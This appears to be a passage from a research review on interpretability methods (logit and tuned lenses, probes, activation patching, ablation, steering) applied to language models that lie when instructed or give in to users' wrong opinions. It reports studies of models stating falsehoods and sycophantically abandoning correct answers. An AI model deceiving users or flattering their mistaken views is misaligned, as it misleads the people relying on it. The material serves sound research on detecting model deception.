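The separate-answer and revised-belief explanations can each produce either column, even though the first seems to predict model A's, with b supplying the correct answer until s takes over, and the second seems to predict model B's.

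The TRUE logit minus the FALSE logit is the dot product of the normalized activation with a fixed direction, the TRUE row of W_U minus the FALSE row. So the logit lens is a frozen probe whose direction comes from the model instead of from labels. Under the separate-answer equation, h = bu + sv, the logit difference for the Tokyo sentence under the honest prompt is the belief component's contribution plus the answer component's. The lying prompt flips the sign of the answer component, so its contribution is subtracted instead.

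Suppose that in model A the belief component contributes 2 at layers 16, 24 and 32, while the answer component contributes 0.5, 4 and 6. The lying scores are then 1.5, −2 and −4. Applying σ to these scores gives the probabilities in the table. Model B has b = +1 throughout, but its belief component is at right angles to the direction the lens reads, so it contributes nothing to the scores and the lens can't detect it. Model B's answer component contributes 2.5, 6 and 8 at the same layers.

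The rotated-direction explanation gives the same activations and therefore the same two columns. On the revised-belief explanation, the lying score is the honest score multiplied by b. This produces Model A's column if b is 0.6 at layer 16, about −0.33 at layer 24 and −0.5 at layer 32, which would mean that the model retrieves Tokyo's true location and then revises its belief within the same forward pass. It produces Model B's column if b is already −1 by layer 16.

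If the lens reading at layer 16 in Model A's column reflects the fact about Tokyo, the prompt can't have reversed every trace of that fact by that layer.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works only if a middle layer encodes answers roughly as the last layer does. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer.

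Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction at each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector c_ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ).

To fit the correction, researchers keep the model fixed, run ordinary text through it, and adjust A_ℓ and c_ℓ until the decoded probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

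The tuned lens is more reliable in early layers, but its training introduces the same aliasing that affects probes fitted on honest prompts. In ordinary text, a model's output probably agrees with the facts it represents most of the time, so the correction can learn to translate a represented fact into the matching answer. Under a lying prompt, the tuned lens might then show the correct answer in a middle layer even if the model itself never turns the fact into an answer.

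### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) started this line of work with *Overthinking the Truth*, a study of how models copy mistakes. Their prompts contained worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review for the model to classify. The labels were all correct in one version and consistently wrong in the other, so that every positive review had the label "Negative" and vice versa. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets. To correct for a model's general preference for one label, they compared the correct label's probability on each item with its typical probability across the dataset.

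After 40 examples with false labels, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 with correct labels. On tasks with more than two classes, it increasingly chose the wrong label the examples implied, so its errors weren't just random.

Logit-lens accuracy was similar for the two versions in early layers and then diverged sharply. Halawi and colleagues located the split at the layer where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it was between layers 13 and 17.

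They then removed the late layers and decoded the answer from the remaining layers, which amounts to stopping the model early. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | False labels, all layers | False labels, stopped early | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
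| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Stopping early clearly helped GPT-J, although it recovered only about 37% of the accuracy lost to the false labels. The gains for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX are small enough to be noise. Llama-2-7B did better on all 14 datasets with only its first 19 layers than with the full model.

To find out what the late layers add, Halawi and colleagues removed only the attention heads from those layers. GPT-J's accuracy with false labels rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed the whole layers. They then looked for heads that, when processing a new item, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between false and correct labels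 by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. Applying the logit lens to the output of individual heads showed that the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's.

These results fit the separate-answer explanation well, because late heads copy a label from the prompt and add it to the answer. But the false examples may also have taught the model a new code in which "Negative" means positive. The "wrong" label would then be correct, and b would never have been in question. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing the film-review labels with "A" and "B". If the model had learned only a code, the curves should have looked the same, but the middle layers beat chance only when the labels had their ordinary meanings. So the early accuracy depends on what "Positive" and "Negative" mean, though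 it could still come from a loose association between a word like "dreadful" and the label "Negative" rather than a judgement about the review.

### Newer models

Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose's group saw the same pattern with the tuned lens in additional models, including a small version of BLOOM. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a more extreme version in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The logit lens gave about 100% accuracy at layers 9 to 11 with both misleading and control examples. By layer 14, accuracy had dropped to 0% with the misleading examples, but it had also dropped to 49% with the control examples, so misleading labels can't account for the whole fall. Activation patching also had its largest effect in these late layers, peaking at 6.7% for a single layer.

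Those two models are small, and there is some reason to expect the lens to be less useful in newer ones. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du et al., 2026) measured what share of its layers a model could skip on ordinary questions while losing at most 5 points of accuracy, assuming perfect knowledge of how similar each layer's output was to the final one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama-3-8B 0.18% and Qwen3-8B 0.10%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception at 7.26%.

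Wei and colleagues didn't use misleading prompts, so this doesn't contradict the earlier findings. A middle layer could also favour the correct option while differing from the final layer in most other ways. But the output matrix is less suitable for decoding middle layers that are less similar to the final layer, so failing to find the correct answer in them is weaker evidence that it is absent.

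### A user's opinion

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of pressure, a user's wrong opinion. Seven models answered MMLU questions accompanied by a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

They followed each option x through the layers with a Decision Score based on the logit lens:

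DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

The lowest and highest scores are taken over the four options, so the favourite always scores 1 and the least favoured 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct option nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers, with or without the opinion. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19. The model came to prefer the correct option when no opinion was given, but with the opinion, the user's option moved ahead at about layer 19 and the correct option never gained a strong lead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift came at about layer 22.

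This looks like model B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's opinion both stops a fact-based preference from forming and overrides what the model has learned. The lens can't establish either claim. It reads the letters A to D, and a model can represent that Tokyo is in Japan well before it links that fact to an option's letter. Even without the user's opinion, the correct letter had no clear lead in the early layers. The score also doesn't show how strong a preference is. The first option scores 1 whether the logits are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 or 10, 0, 0 and 0.

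Wang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether late layers cause the agreement. Replacing an activation from the opinion run with one from the plain run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse replacement raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last. Patching the last layer at the position just before the answer carries over the other run's finished answer. The 47% is close to Llama's usual rate of agreement, which was 46% to 49% when users also stated their level of expertise. So the patch probably shows only that the last layer determines the output, and gives little evidence about what happened between layers 16 and 19.

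### Three models that agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, patched many layers instead of one, which gives a much better idea of where pressure takes effect. They used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. One asks what Kant thought was good without qualification, and the correct option is D, a good will. They then added arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong option. These arguments appeared either in a user's message or as the assistant's own earlier messages. Every prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the next token would be a letter.

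With the logit lens, the wrong letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 in both versions. In the patching experiment, Kumarappan and Mujoo took an activation from a run without the arguments and inserted it into a run with the arguments, at the position just before the answer. In the user-message version, the arguments had lowered the probability of the correct letter by 0.764.

| Layer of the patch | Rise in the probability of the correct letter |
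|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 |

A clean activation inserted at layer 12 doesn't help, because later attention heads still bring in the other models' claims. By layer 18, the heads have already brought those claims in, so a clean activation inserted there carries through to the output. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same range of layers in Mistral-7B. The effect starts at about layer 14, three layers before the lens shows the wrong letter ahead, so an opinion can influence the model before the lens shows any change of answer.

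The result shows when the pressure acts at that position. It doesn't show whether the pressured run still contains the correct answer, because the correct answer in this experiment comes from the clean run.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also fitted a probe on clean runs to predict the correct letter, froze it and applied it under pressure. At the last layer, the probe was right 18.75% of the time when the arguments came from a user and 1.5% when they appeared as the assistant's own messages. A probe that had merely lost the signal would score about 25%, the rate expected by chance. The 1.5% score therefore means that the probe was systematically predicting wrong letters, which they call substitution.

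Substitution describes the readout and doesn't require a changed belief. The model answered all of these questions correctly in the clean runs, so those runs can't show whether the probe reads what the model believes or the answer the model is about to give. A probe that reads the upcoming answer would also score close to zero once the model gives in on nearly every question.

An average above chance can be ambiguous too. When a single user insisted on the wrong answer, the probe scored 35.5%. The signal may have weakened on every question, or it may have reversed completely on some questions and not at all on others.

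Kumarappan and Mujoo use another word, suppression, for the mechanism behind the change. They split the activations at layer 19 into sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. They then reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their average values in clean runs. On a sample of 50 questions, this lowered the probability of the wrong letter by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for those it had strengthened. They conclude that pressure mainly weakens the features of clean reasoning and doesn't switch on a special circuit for agreeing.

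A readout can therefore strongly favor a wrong answer while the main change inside the model is a weaker signal for the right one. In the notation used here, b would be close to 0 and s would be wrong, which is neither an intact belief nor a belief in the wrong answer. But the evidence for this is incomplete. Resetting the features raised the probability of the correct letter by only 3.5 points, and most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options. Some of the features also responded to particular answer letters, so they don't cleanly represent reasoning about the question.

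The same experiments show how much the result depends on the token position. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured how often an activation at layer 25 was closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one. When they dropped the words "The correct answer is (" and read the activation at the start of the assistant's reply, this share was between 43.5% and 48.5% in all 16 conditions, so the pressure appeared to make no difference. But they were still using averages computed at the old position. After they recomputed the averages at the new position, the share in a version with four other models was 8% when none of the four argued for the wrong answer and 68% when all did.

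### Answers that change as the model reasons

The studies above follow an answer through the layers at one token position. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer can also change from one token to the next, because the model makes another pass through its layers for each new token and can use everything it has written so far.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tracked this with tuned lenses that they trained for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The prompts included a suggestion from the user or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. At each layer, they computed

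ΔL = logit of the model's original answer − logit of the suggested answer,

where the original answer is the one that the model gives without any suggestion. They split each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured ΔL along the way.

Before the models had written anything, the last layer already leaned towards the suggested answer, though less so when the prompt asked for reasoning. Feng and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the model followed the suggestion when it answered directly and whether it did so after reasoning.

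| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Change in ΔL during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in | Gave in | Moves further towards the suggestion |
| Gave in | Held firm | Moves from the suggestion to the original answer |
| Held firm | Gave in | Moves from the original answer to the suggestion |
| Held firm | Held firm | Stays with the original answer |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the tendency to agree develops during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't fix it in advance. The gradual shifts support this, but part of the pattern comes from grouping the questions by final answer, which meant each curve had to end on that answer's side. The useful information is therefore in the path each curve takes. ΔL also doesn't measure truth, because the original answer may be wrong, and half of the data were moral and cultural questions with no agreed answer.

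Reasoning before answering had a large effect on behaviour in some models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct one in 38.3% of cases if it answered directly and in 8.2% if it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

This shift may be a real change of belief. If a model works through a calculation and finds that the suggested answer is wrong, the written steps give it new evidence. But the lens could also be picking up an answer that the text has just stated. The text sometimes helps to distinguish these cases. On factual questions where the models gave in after reasoning, the text most often supported another answer, or none, then switched abruptly to the suggested one. That looks more like an answer separate from the reasoning than a belief changed by it.

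### From a correct middle layer to a belief

Suppose the lens shows TRUE for the Tokyo sentence at layer 16 and FALSE at layer 32. To conclude that the model still believes Tokyo is in Japan, we would have to assume that the reading at layer 16 reflects a belief and that this belief is still there at layer 32.

The first assumption can fail because information in a middle layer may be left over from the input, like the stated secret bit in Jayabahu's game. The lens might also favour TRUE only because the model associates Tokyo with Japan. The negated sentence "Tokyo is not in Japan" can test this, because the association would still push towards TRUE but the correct answer is FALSE. If the middle layers favour FALSE under the lying prompt and the last layer outputs TRUE, the association can't explain the middle-layer result.

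Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual items, so a claim about what the model believes needs the curve for each item. In *In-Context Fixation*, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, so every item must have changed from right to wrong. In GPT-J, it falls only from 47.7% to 37.4%, and some items may have gone from wrong to right while more went the other way.

The order of the layers doesn't mean that beliefs come first and decisions later. At a middle layer, the lens decodes a partial sum as if it were complete. If that readout revealed the model's real belief, a model that favoured FALSE for "Tokyo is in Japan" at layer 16 and correctly answered TRUE at layer 32 would believe that Tokyo is not in Japan. Late layers can also make answers worse when nothing in the prompt is misleading. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the layer where the curves split improved accuracy on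 most datasets even with correct examples. And if a prompt already reverses the readout at the first layer where truth can be decoded, no earlier layer will show the correct answer.

The second assumption, that the belief is still there at the end, is harder to test with a lens. Under the separate-answer explanation, model A's belief component still contributes 2 at layer 32 and its answer component contributes −6, but the lens shows only the total of −4. The total would be the same if the belief component had disappeared and the answer component contributed −4. A mixed-fit probe at the last layer can help distinguish these cases, because it can look for the fact along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. Jayabahu's mixed-fit probes could still read the secret bit at that layer.

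## Changing one internal variable at a time

Probes and lenses read activations without changing them, so they can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. Activation patching can test this. Ideally, researchers would replace b, p or s alone, but many experiments change several at once.

### Patching the Tokyo sentence

Activation patching takes two runs of the same model, a source that supplies an activation and a target that receives it.

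1. Run the Tokyo sentence with the honest prompt and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run it again with the lying prompt, and overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the answer with the unpatched one.

Researchers often measure the effect on the logit difference, Δ = logit of TRUE − logit of FALSE, and rescale it:

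normalised logit difference = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target).

A value of 0 means the patch left the target run's Δ unchanged, and 1 means it moved Δ all the way to the source run's value. Suppose Δ is 6 in the honest run, −4 in the lying run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised difference is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. The patch closed only half the gap, but the model now answers TRUE because Δ is above zero.

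An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. Researchers write the hypothesis as an equation, such as s = p × b, and guess which part of the activation encodes each variable. They then swap the part for one variable between runs and check whether the model gives the answer the equation predicts for the new value.

### What each swap should do

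For the Tokyo sentence under the lying prompt, b = +1, p = −1 and s = −1, so the model answers FALSE. The table shows what the model should answer after a swap, depending on which run supplies the new value. The Chicago sentence falsely places Chicago in Canada. In the last column, the instruction to lie covers only the first answer, and the user then asks which currency a visitor to Tokyo would need.

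| Replaced in the Tokyo lying run | Source: Tokyo, honest | Source: Chicago, lying | Source: Chicago, honest | Later question about currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | "Yen" less likely if b comes from Chicago |
| p | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | Still "yen" |
| s | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | Still "yen" |
| All three | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | "Yen" less likely if the source is Chicago |

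The first two rows assume that the swap happens before the model has combined p and b. Each variable produces its own pattern across the three sources, so a researcher could try all three to tell which variable part of the activation encodes. The problem with patching a whole layer is that it replaces everything at once, which gives the source's own answer, the same result as replacing s.

The honest run on the same sentence is the obvious source for the patch, but the least informative. Replacing p, s or everything with values from that run gives TRUE. If the lying prompt had revised the model's belief, replacing b would also give TRUE, because this would restore the original b. An honest answer after such a patch is therefore compatible with both a revised and an unchanged belief.

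Explanations that predict the same immediate answer can predict different answers to the later question. In the invented activations, replacing the second component moves the Tokyo sentence from (1, −2) to (1, 2). If that component represents the answer separately from the fact, the replacement leaves the fact unchanged and the model should still answer "yen". If the lying prompt instead rotated the truth direction to (1, −2), the new activation has a score of 1 − 4 = −3 along it. Later layers that read the fact along that direction would treat the sentence as false, so "yen" should become less likely.

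A changed answer to the later question would be more informative than an unchanged one, because when the question mentions Tokyo again, the model can retrieve the country from its weights without using the patched activation.

### Restoring honest answers in Llama

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) applied patching to lies early on, in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat simple statements that a smaller version of the model had classified correctly with more than 85% confidence, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. When prompted to lie, the large model tended to output FALSE for every statement until they started its reply with words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best lying prompts, it then got fewer than 5% of the statements right.

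Campbell and colleagues first fitted truth probes to the output of each attention head at the last token. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred between honest and lying prompts, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, transfer accuracy fell for many probes, in some cases to 10%, and the probe directions for honest and lying prompts became nearly opposite. They suggest that, when prompted to lie, the model estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23.

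The patching experiment pointed to the same layers. The researchers copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To narrow this down, they left one head at a time out of the patch on 50 statements and kept the 46 heads whose absence lowered accuracy. These are 0.9% of the heads in the model.

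Patching only those 46 heads worked better than patching all the heads in the five layers. The lying model's accuracy on scientific facts rose from 4.4% to 83.0%, compared with 96.2% for the honest model. Patching the same heads also worked with other prompts and topics, but the results varied. Accuracy on scientific facts reached 98.1% with one other lying prompt. On statements about inventions, accuracy reached only 40.2% with the original prompt, about half the honest model's 81.1%.

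Patching the 46 heads at only the last token raised accuracy on scientific facts to just 8.8%. Patching them at the last 10 tokens raised it to 35.2%, and at the last 15, to 70.4%. Much of the relevant information therefore reaches the answer through earlier tokens, although probes of lying often use only the last one.

Campbell and colleagues always used an honest run on the same statement as the source, so the 46 heads could encode p, s or a revised b. They acknowledge that the flip could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something related to the answer tokens. Honest runs on other statements would have helped distinguish these possibilities. For example, patching the heads from the honest Chicago run should make the model answer TRUE about Tokyo if they encode p, and FALSE if they encode s.

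Campbell and colleagues also found that attention layers before layer 40 added almost nothing directly to the logit difference, and that most of the direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75. This suggests that the 46 heads supply something that later layers turn into an answer, which fits p better than s. They also erased the linearly readable truth information from the last 15 tokens. Erasing it in layers 19 to 23 was among the changes that affected accuracy most. But under any single prompt that the model follows, erasing the truth also erases the coming answer. The averaged patches in *Representations in Motion* come closer to replacing p alone.

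### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A control condition can separate variables that a single patch would change together. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used one to study how a user's wrong opinion changes a model's answer. They tested three models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it) on science questions from MMLU. Layer numbers below are for Llama.

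Each question appears in three versions. In the plain version of one example, the correct answer is (D), helium, and the model chooses it. In the opinion version, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to B. In the label-swapped version, the user gives no opinion, but helium is now (B) and hydrogen is (D). The model again outputs B, which is now correct.

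The label swap therefore changes the model's output in the same way as the opinion does, but without pressure or a mistake. Anything that happens in both versions is part of the ordinary process of choosing a letter, and anything that happens only in the opinion version has to do with the opinion.

Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and after every swap of letters or contents, but got wrong when the user stated at least one of the wrong options. In Llama, a wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of the questions that passed the correctness checks. Every result on the opinion version comes from the questions whose answers changed, so the unpatched model agrees with the user 100% of the time by construction.

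They then patched the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. When the target was the label-swapped run, the normalised logit difference stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. When the target was the opinion run, the difference began to rise at about layer 12.

Patching layer 14 didn't change the answer in the label-swapped run. It should have changed the answer there too if the letter B had already been in place at that layer, so the information that arrives between layers 12 and 16 is specific to the opinion. The logit lens can't detect this information, since all four letters stay close to 25% until layer 16. Chen and colleagues call the arrival of this information opinion registration, and they call the later step, when the lens can read a letter, answer retrieval. Retrieval begins at layer 18 in Mistral and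 layer 28 in Gemma.

### What the two groups of heads encode

Chen and colleagues next patched individual heads. Late heads that had large effects in the label-swapped run also had large effects in the opinion run, with a correlation of 0.85. For heads up to layer 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and some had a large effect in the opinion run alone. They then fitted probes to the outputs of the ten strongest heads from each range to see which answer each group encodes.

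| Heads | Plain run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads (up to layer 16) | Neither answer strongly | The user's answer |
| Answer retrieval heads (from layer 17) | The correct answer | The user's answer |

Patching four opinion heads from the plain run cut agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating a single opinion head, which means setting its output to zero, raised accuracy in the opinion run from 0% to as much as 44% and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6 points. Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes everything a head does, while patching replaces only what differs between the runs. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion is spread over more heads.

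The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the top ten were the same when the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions without lettered options. Eight were also the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without giving its name or letter.

The output of opinion heads seems to point to an answer rather than contain it. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from a trivia question where the user suggested one wrong answer and inserted it into an unrelated question where the user suggested another. Inserting the output of retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect, as would be expected if their output meant something like "the option the user named", since that would refer to a different answer in the second question.

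Most of this structure predates instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model are also among the top ten in Llama's base model, but the tuned model's ten have more than twice as much effect after tuning as before. The retrieval heads are almost unchanged.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also push back without proposing another answer. When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama abandoned a correct answer on 38.6% of questions, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which left too few Gemma cases to analyse.

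In Llama, only four of the top ten early heads were the same as for a stated opinion, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the new heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the pushback, and replacing their output with its pre-pushback value helped restore that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer.

The heads may instead suppress whatever the model answered before, true or not. The evidence fits both explanations equally well because the model first answered every question in this group correctly, so the correct answer is also its earlier answer. Testing questions that the model first got wrong would separate the two. If the heads then encode and suppress the wrong answer, they are responding to the earlier answer, and their activity is not evidence of what the model takes to be true.

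### Where biased retrieval fits

The mechanism Chen and colleagues describe doesn't fully match any of the three explanations. The user's opinion differs from p because it picks out one of three wrong options, while p only determines whether the context calls for the true answer. The opinion also differs from s because it arrives several layers before the answer and still has to be matched to an option.

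The separate-answer explanation requires the model to keep its original belief while giving the wrong answer. That belief may not exist at the last token, because the retrieval heads appear to fetch hydrogen directly, rather than fetching helium first and then overriding it. The belief could still exist at earlier tokens. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues wrote for the base model, the opinion comes after the options, so adding the opinion doesn't change the activations at the word "helium" or anything the model had worked out about helium by that point.

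The experiment would give the same result whether the model revised its belief or kept its view about helium and retrieved the user's option only for the reply. The revised-belief explanation has some appeal because the user's opinion affects how the model arrives at an answer, much as evidence would. Deciding between the two explanations requires a later question whose answer depends on whether the gas is helium or hydrogen, and Chen and colleagues did not ask one.

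The rotated-direction explanation fits the evidence worst. Mostly the same late heads retrieve the answer in the label-swapped and opinion runs, and the same output matrix can decode it in both, so the model seems to encode its answer the same way with and without the opinion.

A truth probe that reads the answer the model is about to give can therefore reverse even if the model has no step that computes the truth and then negates it.

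### Heads that sycophancy and lying share

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models' beliefs stay unchanged when they detect a user's mistake and agree regardless. Pandey tested twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of prompts. One set has the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with X right in half of the prompts and wrong in the rest. The other asks whether a statement is true or false. For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their average output differed between right and wrong claims.

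The rankings overlapped heavily, sharing between 40% and 87% of their top heads (13 out of 15 in Gemma-2-2B). Pandey also compared the connections between heads with path patching, which replaces only what one head passes to another head or to the output. The effects of individual connections on sycophancy and on the two kinds of lying correlated at more than 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4.

Chen and colleagues point out that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Both sets of prompts contrast right claims with wrong ones, so a head that tracks whether a claim is correct will rank high in both. The overlap is therefore less surprising, but the heads are more relevant here, because a correctness signal that persists while the model agrees with the user would be a good candidate for b.

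It is less clear that the signal persists on trials where the model agrees. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of wrong claims, and Pandey describes the averages as covering wrong-opinion prompts in general, so the difference could come mainly from trials where the model resisted. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong claim in the held-out set. Of its 34 top heads, 25 were still shared.

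Ablation gave conflicting results in these two models. Setting the shared heads to zero raised Gemma's agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This is the expected result if the model needs the signal in order to disagree. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on facts stayed at 50%, but that is the score expected from guessing on balanced questions, so it isn't evidence that the model's knowledge survived.

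In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of a large model do the same job. This explanation is plausible, so an unchanged answer after an ablation doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the removed part.

Two more of Pandey's findings suggest that the signal and the behaviour can vary separately. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. It agreed with wrong claims 3.5% of the time instead of 39%, yet the number of common heads fell only from 57 of 72 to 51. When a user states an opinion on a question with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads respond, but along a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. Finding that two behaviours use the same heads therefore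 doesn't show that the heads encode the same variable for both.

### Removing the request to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used ablation, without copying activations from an honest run. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie or deceive the user. What is the capital of Australia?" and switched off parts of the model to see when it stopped lying.

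Much of the computation that produces the lie happens at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply, which have no content of their own. At these tokens, the model draws on the word "Australia" at around layer 10 and on the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 and 12. The result then passes to the last token at around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lie. On questions that the model rarely got wrong when honest and almost always lied about when told to, zeroing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes.

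A model that answers "Canberra" after an ablation must be supplying the fact itself, because the word isn't in the prompt. But this doesn't prove the fact was present in the unablated lying run. If the ablation stops the request to lie from reaching the later layers, the model processes the question much as it would under an honest prompt, and the request can't change its belief. So removing p early restores the honest answer under all three explanations.

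Logit-lens results from the same study more directly support an unchanged belief. At the question mark, which comes after the instruction to lie, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra". Over the next few tokens, the lens showed "Sydney", "Perth" and finally "Melbourne", which the model output. At least in this example, the model retrieved the correct answer after being told to lie, although the lens doesn't show whether it used that answer to choose a false one.

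### What steering changes

Huan and colleagues also steered the model, using a vector computed at each layer from 200 pairs of prompts that asked for either a lie or the truth. When prompts asked for lies, adding these vectors in the honest direction at layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

Steering adds the same vector to every statement's activations, so it is a poor test of b or s. In the invented activations, the lying prompt puts Tokyo at (1, −2) and Chicago at (−1, 2), and the second component encodes the answer. Replacing that component with its honest value would change it to +2 for Tokyo and −2 for Chicago. Steering by (0, 4) changes it to +2 for Tokyo and +6 for Chicago, so the model answers TRUE to both. Steering therefore biases the model towards one answer, the same ambiguity that affected steering in Jayabahu's game.

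The problem is smaller for p. Every statement under the lying prompt has p = −1, so if the model encodes p in the same way each time, one vector can correct them all. This is probably how the steering by Huan and colleagues works. Their questions have many different correct answers, which a push towards any single word could not have produced. Their steering is therefore evidence that the model has something like an instruction variable, but it doesn't show what the instruction does to b.

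### Splitting a probe into features

A probe's direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this for the general truth direction t_G at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B when the model is told to answer incorrectly. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from 16,384.

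They ranked these features by how closely each feature's direction d matches the probe's direction w, using the size of w · d, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would change the logit difference between TRUE and FALSE. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and only 12 of their top 100.

The researchers then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting them from the activation. They recorded how often the answer changed and how far the probe's readout moved relative to its original size.

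| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and strength of activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the logit difference | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as those closest to the probe, but moved the probe's readout less than a third as far. So how far the readout moves is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, which shows that at least part of what the probe reads affects the output.

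Removing the features that were high in both rankings did not restore truthful answers. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from TRUE to FALSE and 4 from FALSE to TRUE. The researchers interpreted this as a consistent push towards FALSE. However, the model had originally answered TRUE to 710 of the statements, so there were few FALSE answers to change.

The same counts show that the model was hardly lying. It got 40% of the statements right despite the instruction, and removing the features lowered this to 33%. These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 changes were on true statements that the model had correctly labelled TRUE. The features therefore seem to support honest answers on trials where the model disobeyed, and the experiment reveals little about what they do when the model lies.

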